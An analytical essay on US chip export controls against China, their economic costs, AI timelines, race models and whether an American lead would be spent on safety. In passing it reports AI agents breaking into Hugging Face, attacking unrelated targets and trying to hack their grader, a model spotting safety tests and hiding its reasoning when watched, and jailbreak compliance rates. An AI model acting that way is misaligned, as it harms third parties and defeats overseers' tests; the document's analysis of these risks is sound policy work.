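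However motivated Chinese chipmakers are, ASML can't sell them the extreme ultraviolet scanners that the most advanced chips require. China's SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet scanners and exposes the same layer several times to print finer patterns, which takes longer and ruins more chips. An essay published by the Asia Society estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many usable chips per wafer.

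These older scanners are more useful than American officials had hoped. China has several hundred, enough to print millions of high-end dies in 2026, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The limits on lithography therefore make Chinese chips expensive but do not prevent China from making them. For now, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory restricts production more.

Controls on finished chips and controls on chipmaking tools may thus have opposite effects on China's chip industry. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on scanners and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson has therefore proposed dropping the controls on chips and tightening those on tools. His proposal would slow China's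 chip industry, but it would also let Chinese developers buy as much compute as they can afford until that industry matures.

### What lost sales cost American firms

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to an American company when BIS restricts sales to one of its Chinese customers. It covers 250 such events from 2010 to 2022, involving 156 suppliers. In the 20 days after an announcement, a supplier's shares lost 2.5 percent relative to what the wider market's movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of about $130 billion.

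They then followed the suppliers' accounts for the three years before and after the restriction, and compared them with those of similar-sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no restricted customer. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent relative to the other companies. Many suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, perhaps because they feared the goods would be resold. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The restricted Chinese firms recovered better, because they replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and their total number of suppliers barely changed.

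Marco Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind these figures, concludes that controls harm the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. In *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate published by CSIS, he calls the controls a self-inflicted wound for a government that wants leverage over China. But the harm shortens America's lead only if the companies also cut their research. The economists' study did not measure research spending, though it found that investment in buildings and equipment held up. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) does link lost sales to less research, but in a model of what would happen if American chipmakers were shut out of China.

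The CSIS paper *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, then a fellow there, compares research spending at 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after October 2022. Companies that the controls affected raised their spending by 68 percent, and the others by 27 percent. The controls can hardly have caused the increase. The affected companies are the ones that make chips and tools for AI, so they gained most from the AI boom, and their budgets might have grown even faster with Chinese sales.

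The two studies are compatible. Losing a customer normally hurts a supplier, but Nvidia has been selling into a market that can't get enough AI chips. As long as that shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it withholds from China to someone else. The argument about lost research would become much stronger if demand for AI chips fell. CEPA, for example, blames tighter controls in the 1980s for driving American machine tool makers out of business, though they were also losing customers to Japanese rivals at the time.

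### A break-even calculation

If advanced AI arrives within a few years, the controls will have kept chips from China when the chips mattered most. If it takes ten years or more, China will have had time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may mainly have cost American companies revenue. ICLE makes this argument without numbers, and a short calculation makes it more precise.

Let *p* be the chance that advanced AI arrives before China's chip industry matures, meaning before China can make enough good AI chips to do without foreign ones. Suppose the controls add *a* months to the American lead if AI arrives before that point and take away *b* months if it arrives after. The expected gain in months is:

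*p × a − (1 − p) × b*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *b / (a + b)*. If the controls would add 12 months in the early case and subtract six in the late one, the threshold is 6/18, or one third. By this measure, the controls are worth having if the chance of early arrival is better than one in three.

| Months gained if AI comes early (*a*) | Months lost if AI comes late (*b*) | Controls pay if the chance of early arrival exceeds |
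|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 33 percent |
| 6 | 3.6 | 38 percent |
| 6 | 6 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 6 | 67 percent |

A gain of 12 months is probably an overestimate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the controls would have to cut China's compute by 90% to add that much. Even controls that let no chips through would add only about 5 to 10 months by the earlier estimate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's entire lag is 6 to 7 months, and would be 13 to 14 if its developers could not follow closely behind American ones.

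A loss of six months looks too pessimistic. At the same growth rate, the controls would have to leave China with about three times as much compute in the late case as it would have had without them. Huawei would first have to replace all the American chips that China could otherwise have bought, and then produce twice that total again. If the controls instead doubled China's eventual compute, the loss would be 3.6 months. With that loss and a gain of six months, the threshold would be 38 percent, close to the original third. Nobody has measured the gain or the loss, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between them.

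The calculation leaves out a great deal:

- A month of lead may not be worth the same in both cases. If a month in the early case is worth twice as much as one in the late case, the threshold in the first row falls from 33 to 20 percent.
- The government can influence *p*. Controls on chipmaking tools delay the maturity of China's industry and so make it likelier that AI arrives first. A deliberate slowdown of American AI development does the reverse, which is awkward for people who want both a slowdown and chip controls.
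- Neither AI nor a chip industry arrives on a single day. China might be able to make half the chips it needs when AI can do half of all office work.
- The government can change its mind. It could drop the controls in 2030 if AI had stalled, but Huawei would keep the factories it had built in the meantime.
- The result is only a number of months. It doesn't count lost revenue, quarrels with allies or any effect on the risk of war, and it takes for granted that a longer lead is useful.

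### When advanced AI might arrive

The Brookings Institution's *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026) explicitly bases its case for looser controls on a forecast that AI progress has stalled and models are becoming interchangeable commodities. In that case, it argues, strict controls would shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to steadily improving Chinese chips. The article says a blockade of high-end chips might have made sense if AI far beyond human ability were imminent, because the first country to reach it could gain a permanent advantage.

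Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had started from the same question in *Foreign Affairs* a month earlier and made the opposite case. They argued that if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, a rival will find it hard to copy quickly, so the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

The conditional in the Brookings article is still reasonable, but AI progress sped up in 2026 instead of reaching the plateau the article forecast. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic withheld the most important data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't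 check how accurate that estimate is. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the old pace.

The report changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, but he would be surprised if no AI had come close by the end of 2028.

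China's chip industry is unlikely to mature that soon, since a shortage of Chinese memory could limit Huawei's output through 2028. The chance of early arrival must therefore be at least as high as the chance of arrival before 2029, so it is well over one third on either of these forecasts and over one half on Mowshowitz's. Anyone who accepts these dates and still opposes the controls has to argue that the controls add very little to the lead or do unusually great damage later, as in the last row of the table.

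These dates could easily move again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later. Forecasts that can shift by a year or more after a single report are a weak basis for a policy that takes years to work.

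Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, strengthens the case for tight controls now. A laboratory can hire only so many good human researchers, but once AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on how many chips the laboratory has to run them on. An advantage in compute would then compound, and a small early lead could grow. On this view, the months before that point matter far more than any later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

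Rhodium Group reports that Jensen Huang, who has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and his allies regard recursive self-improvement as one more step in the normal course of AI development. Rhodium identifies the central question as whether fully automated AI research gives the front-runner a decisive lead or takes effect gradually. Companies have for years used AI to write code and tune their chips, which fits the gradual view, but no model can yet build its successor without people. Theft could also end a decisive lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the finished model. China would still need chips to run many copies, so the controls would retain some value.

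### What happened to the Cold War controls

If advanced AI takes longer than these forecasts suggest, the controls will have to work for decades. The United States has tried this before, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which it founded with allies in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Most NATO members and Japan took part, agreeing on lists of banned goods until CoCom dissolved in 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a history of the committee, draws mostly discouraging lessons for the chip controls.

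CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it restricted a narrow range of military goods, but its lists kept growing. In the 1970s American officials began to worry more about manufacturing know-how than about products, and know-how is much harder to separate from civilian trade. By the 1980s the Defense Department was insisting on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Sullivan promised a "small yard" with a "high fence" for the chip controls, but they have expanded in much the same way. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper published by the Census Bureau, finds that the share of American exports under control doubled between 2010 and 2024. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that the chip controls have spread from a few critical technologies to large parts of the industry.

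Technology also got past CoCom's export controls. About a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology by the early 1980s. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The department had an interest in stressing the danger, but the legal record also suggests that the controls were porous. CoCom members granted themselves thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s.

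Allies undercut one another as well. Toshiba of Japan had refused to sell advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union until it learned that French firms were already selling similar ones. It then made the sale together with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, and the machines helped a Leningrad shipyard make submarine propellers too quiet for NATO to track.

Cooperation among allies is harder now than it was under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than a tenth of CoCom members' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once, while the United States now negotiates with each government separately. Chinese chipmakers used the delay between the American announcement and the allied ones to stockpile deep ultraviolet scanners.

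It's less clear how much CoCom achieved. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, judged that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. But the Soviet Union's worst problem was its own economy. Managers with production quotas to meet gained nothing by adopting a new machine. At one chemical plant, they made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say how many turns and with which hands. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology, as their success in solar panels and batteries shows, so a Chinese firm that obtains a controlled machine will probably learn more from it than a Soviet factory did.

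CoCom's history is more worrying for people who expect AI to develop slowly. Its serious problems began more than 20 years after it was founded, and chip controls that are needed only until 2030 do not have to last that long. But the chip controls have leaked faster than CoCom did, with smuggling and rentals already large within four years.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Selling chips to China could avoid these problems, because China would have less reason to make or steal chips it could buy. The strongest version of the dependence strategy has three steps. First, Chinese programmers keep writing for CUDA, and each year's software makes it more expensive to switch. Second, Nvidia's sales deprive Huawei of revenue and of users who would find faults in its chips, so Huawei improves more slowly. Third, the United States keeps the power to stop deliveries in a crisis, perhaps just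 when advanced AI arrives and China most wants more chips. In the break-even calculation, the strategy gives up some lead today to avoid the later loss.

There is some historical support for this. Hanson found that an influx of Western equipment left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on more of it. The potential revenue is also large. Huang once estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*).

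The first step has held up well. Esposito and Sergi note that Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Eight years of restrictions and a national campaign for self-sufficiency have therefore not ended their preference for Nvidia. But Beijing held back most of the chips. Castro, who wants American firms to sell more in China, acknowledges that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington permits it.

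The second step doesn't work during a shortage, when Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Z.ai had so little compute after one release that it cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their earlier level, according to the Asia Society essay. An H200 sold to such a company adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei, and the essay warns that it might free Huawei chips for export to other countries. Nvidia could take customers from Huawei only once Chinese factories could meet demand, and by then Huawei's chips would probably be better and its customers easier to keep.

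The third step also has a gap, because stopping deliveries doesn't disable the chips already in Chinese data centres. If China had bought a million H200s before a crisis, it could keep using them during the crisis, and the United States could withhold only further deliveries.

Supporters of the strategy can fairly reply that Beijing refuses American chips because it learned from the controls not to rely on them. This is a good argument against having imposed the controls, but dependence would still be hard to restore. Beijing would have to believe that Washington wouldn't cut off the supply again, even though the strategy's main security benefit is Washington's ability to do so.

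## Whether a lead over China makes AI safer

People who fear misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, value a lead over China as spare time. A developer whose closest rival is a few weeks behind has a strong reason to skip tests and release its next model. If the rival were a year behind, the developer could stop for months to fix a problem and still be first. For chip controls to reduce misalignment in this way, four things have to be true:

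- A longer lead gives American developers slack, meaning time they can lose without China overtaking them.
- They use the slack to slow down.
- The extra time results in better-aligned AI.
- Nobody else builds a dangerous system in the meantime.

### Amodei's argument for slack

Dario Amodei set out this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released R1. The interviewer asked how someone who had warned about AI races could support export controls. Amodei replied that if the two countries were level, each would have good reason to keep pushing ahead. He agreed with opponents of American safety laws that China would overtake the United States if it slowed itself down. He saw controls as a partial solution because they hold China back instead of speeding the United States up. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps "spend six months of those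 two years" on making its AI safe, which would still leave it 18 months ahead.

He applied the argument to China and not to Anthropic's American competitors because a single law can bind every company in the United States, but no authority can bind both the US and Chinese governments.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that the greatest danger lies in a tight race where each side drops its precautions for fear of the other. Anthropic made the same case in its May 2026 policy paper and added that officials may hesitate to regulate AI at all if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind.

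In September 2026 Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each AI company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with China.

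He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When others called for a pause in 2023, he saw no good use for the extra time, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

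The essay argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them, according to the summary in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). Amodei therefore wanted a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Jake Sullivan used the same words in 2022. In a passage quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), Amodei predicted that his proposed measures would significantly widen the lead over the next three to five years.

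Amodei's example from 2025 used a two-year lead, and in his 2026 essay he hopes for one or two extra years of work on safety. The measured US lead over China is only four to eight months. Unless export controls lengthen it a great deal, most of that extra time would have to come from an agreement that also slows China.

Bauschard, who teaches debating, makes the more fundamental objection that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that whichever country builds it will control it. If nobody can control the most advanced AI, the leading country will only be the first to lose control of it. This objection is fair against anyone who treats the lead as a prize in itself, but weaker against the slack argument, in which the lead is useful only because the leader can give some of it up.

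### A lead as the start of a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want a lead for a different purpose. They think superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, so they want a worldwide halt to frontier development until researchers understand such systems, which might take decades.

In Barnett and Scher's account, how a halt could begin depends on the size of the American lead. With a large enough lead, the US government could stop development at home first, then use the remaining time to negotiate an international halt and work out how to verify it. Stopping first would be a sacrifice, so it would also signal that the United States takes the danger seriously. If the American lead were small or nonexistent, China would have to stop at the same time. Barnett and Scher therefore list tight chip controls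 among the ways to keep frontier development concentrated in the United States, but they warn that some of these ways could speed up AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejects this use of the lead. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Both sides want chip controls, so a supporter of the controls may want a careful race or no race at all.

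### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the argument mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

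A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s − Δ*, so a victory is worth at most *s − Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to cut corners as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which is true when *s* is no greater than *Δ/e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford, so it stops exactly there:

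*risk of disaster = 1 − Δ/e* (or zero, if *Δ* is larger than *e*)

A lead of 1 is just enough to allow complete safety when the follower has maximum enmity. Converting that lead into months requires an assumption about how long complete safety would take. The table shows the risk under two illustrative assumptions.

| Lead | Safety takes 24 months, *e* = 1 | Safety takes 24 months, *e* = 0.5 | Safety takes 10 years, *e* = 1 |
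|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75 percent | 50 percent | 95 percent |
| 12 months | 50 percent | 0 | 90 percent |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 80 percent |

Lengthening the lead from six months to 12 lowers the risk by 25 percentage points in the first case, 50 in the second and only five in the third, so the value of the controls depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Halving the follower's enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling the lead, so a policy that improves one but worsens the other may not lower the risk at all. For example, if safety takes 24 months and controls raise the lead from six months to nine but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk stays at 50 percent.

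Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams or more information can increase the danger. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity each draw a capability at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of one half. If both teams know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to one third, because they often discover that their capabilities are close.

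The model simplifies real races by assuming a single winner, a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and no luck, so the team with the highest *c − s* always finishes first. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, adds luck and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage makes victory much more likely. It also finds that teams take more risks when they discover they are level, while a team that discovers it is far ahead or far behind invests more in safety. *To Regulate or Not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), finds that cutting corners on safety works best when a decisive advantage can be won soon. In a longer race, careful developers can do better if accidents are likely enough.

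The basic link between a lead and safety still holds with these refinements. But in the original model, the leader always uses its whole lead for safety because it knows the exact risk and loses everything in a disaster. Only evidence about real companies and governments can show whether they behave this way.

### Whether anyone spends the lead

The clearest test so far came when Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months. In his 2025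 example, Amodei imagined using a quarter of the lead.

The delay to AI progress is much shorter than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use what they find in the later run.

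Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait after it trains each new frontier model, during which it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Under the same forecasting model, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A short wait repeated with every model therefore slows AI more than one long wait before a single training run.

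A company can also use its lead to move staff to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens had already moved. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of this work also protects the lead, since a rival that stole the model weights would catch up at once.

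Outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post still argues that the delay was real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even so, a rival deciding whether to slow down too has little evidence to rely on.

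OpenAI's record is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

The US government has shown more interest in having a lead over China than in using it to make AI safer. President Trump dismissed calls for the government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", which would make every month given up a loss. His administration isn't against all precautions, though. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super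 Intelligence supports steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators.

Some technology executives have cited the race with China to argue against safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against regulation partly by warning of a Chinese victory. A longer US lead should weaken this argument, but people who oppose slowing down have seldom said how long a lead would have to be to change their minds.

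Some precautions require hardly any lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that the most discussed American safety bills mainly affect the biggest companies, which would have to disclose information such as the rules they train their models to follow. These disclosures would not delay the United States by months. If safety required only such laws, the argument that a lead provides slack for safety would add little to the case for chip controls.

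### The race among American companies

In the race model, the rival best placed to overtake the leader limits how careful the leader can be, and for an American company that rival may well be another American company. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory and two months ahead of its closest American competitor. If the enmity between the company and each rival is the same, only the two-month lead affects how careful it is. Chip controls could then double the Chinese lag without making the company any more careful.

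American companies might mind losing to each other less than a Chinese laboratory minds losing to them. An American rival two months behind with an enmity of 0.25 allows the leader as much safety as a Chinese rival eight months behind with an enmity of 1. Even then, pushing the Chinese laboratory further back would not allow the leader any more safety, because the American rival would still limit it to the same level.

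Commercial competition makes it hard for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. According to 80,000 Hours, a company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI research internationally. Their letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

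American companies can therefore use a lead over China to slow down much more easily if they do so together. Amodei accepts this, so his plan includes coordination among companies in democracies. He says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. His November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. Without something like this, export controls would give the American industry extra time that no single company could safely use.

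### How well anyone can measure the lead

A company or government that wants to use part of its lead to make AI safer has to know roughly how long that lead is. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Published estimates of China's lag range from two months to 14, which gives his argument some support.

An official unwilling to take any risk of falling behind would have to plan for the low end of that range. If the true lead were seven months and the lowest estimate two, five months of the lead would go unused. Better measurement could make some of that time usable without withholding more chips. But it might also show that China was closer than anyone thought, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' result, both sides would then take more risks.

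ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The American government could check whether American companies are holding back models by placing evaluators inside them, but it has no such access to Chinese laboratories.

### How much time alignment needs

The most important disagreement is over how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the danger very small would take many years, and they conclude that the US lead can't provide that much time. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades. Watertight chip controls would add perhaps five to 10 months to the lead, which is a large part of the time Amodei asks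 for but very little if the work takes decades.

Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment that could show whether a lead makes AI safer, and some of their existing tests are getting less reliable. 80,000 Hours reports that in about half of the safety tests, Astra could tell that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, extra months of testing would add little confidence, though the time might still help researchers find better tests.

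Zvi Mowshowitz also criticizes Amodei's optimism, though he agrees with most of Amodei's proposals, including the three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build advanced AI safely, or how Anthropic would notice if they couldn't.

A short lead could still be valuable if the easiest improvements come first. Anthropic's thousands of security fixes did not require a complete theory of alignment. If slowing down in 2023 was pointless because the models were too weak to learn from, a month of delay should be most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems very similar to the dangerous ones. This favours saving the lead for later, but companies that wait too long may pass that point before they recognise it.

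### Misaligned models built in America

Chip controls do nothing directly about a misaligned model built by an American company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that turned public opinion in 2026, including break-ins by models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

The controls may even increase the risk of misalignment, because the chips withheld from China mostly go to American developers, who can then train stronger models sooner. Those developers can more than make up for this if they use their lead to slow down. If they don't, the main effect of the controls on misalignment could be that the first dangerous system arrives sooner, although China's would arrive later. Someone who worries only about Chinese carelessness would accept that exchange, but someone who thinks every developer is equally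 likely to fail should not.

### Whether China would overtake a slower America

If American developers slowed down, their lead might shrink less than expected, because Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distill American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data months after American developers do, at a much lower price. They would lose some of these advantages if American developers slowed down.

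Suppose this help is worth about six months of progress to China, and American companies start delaying each new model's release by another six months. Chinese laboratories would then be learning from material that is six months older, and the real gap might not change much. Limits on compute or on automated research would set the United States back more, but according to ChinaTalk it would probably still keep some of its lead. By the formula used earlier, halving American compute would set the United States back 3.6 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

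This protection disappears if American companies succeed in stopping distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Without distillation, China would fall further behind at first. But its progress would also depend less on America's, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

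### Unmonitored chips and a reckless follower

Controls also affect how well governments could supervise AI later. A halt or slowdown is easiest to arrange when frontier AI requires many thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies have them. Barnett and Scher ask how far AI can spread before a worldwide halt becomes impossible, and chip controls slow that spread. To enforce the controls, BIS and the chipmakers also have to record who bought which chips and where the chips are, and inspectors would need the same information under a future agreement.

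Yet the controls also encourage Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, which American exporters don't record and Nvidia's software can't locate. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese-made chips already supplied about a third of China's compute. Foreign inspectors could examine these chips only with Beijing's permission. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia are much easier to supervise, because a foreign company runs the data centre and can see how much each customer uses. If the November rule moves that work onto Huawei chips in China, the United States will have reduced China's compute but will also know less about the compute that remains. A future agreement could still provide for counting Chinese chips as they leave the factory, since few factories can make them, but Beijing would have to agree to that too.

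A follower with little chance of winning otherwise may also take more risks. In the first column of the table above, a leader with a six-month lead can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 25 percent, and the follower's level drops to zero. This does no harm in the original model, because the follower never wins. But if luck affects the outcome, or the leader slows down too much, the least careful developer may finish first.

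Chinese laboratories appear to be less careful in some respects. Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, though, and the test measures misuse rather than misalignment. It's also unclear whether a shortage of chips has made them less careful. A laboratory with few chips may run fewer safety tests, but it will also have more trouble building a model powerful enough to escape control.

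At least some people on the Chinese side feel this pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that if he held up his company's training, others would build equally good models anyway. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His position corresponds to that of a follower with high enmity in the model.

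The leader would have some protection against a reckless follower. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If so, a lead gives defenders time to prepare for dangerous abilities before a second developer has them. The leader could get this benefit without slowing down, but only if its own AI is trustworthy.

### Four plans for four levels of political will

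So whether controls help depends on what governments and companies are prepared to do with the time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by political will. The table's last column is an inference from the race model and the evidence above, not Greenblatt's rating.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety | What chip controls add |
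|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement mostly ends the race | About 10 years | Little extra time, and possibly more Chinese chips that are hard to monitor |
| B | The US government makes lead time a top security priority | One to three years | A great deal, because the lead supplies the time |
| C | The leading company will spend its lead, with little government help | Two to nine months | Something, if the nearest careless rival is Chinese |
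| D | The leading company won't spend much, but 10 to 30 employees take the risk seriously | Very little | Almost nothing |

People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the controls if they expect different plans. Someone who expects Plan B will want the longest lead possible. Someone who expects Plan D will see no reason to think a longer lead would result in more safety work, and may worry about the additional chips going to American companies. A supporter of Plan A may care more about whether inspectors can find China's chips than about how many China has.

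The AI Futures Project's Plan A, described in Semafor's *View*, is for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Lifland would have the United States stop its AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. His fallback, if China insisted on racing, is to resume development as slowly as possible without losing and to try to slow China down.

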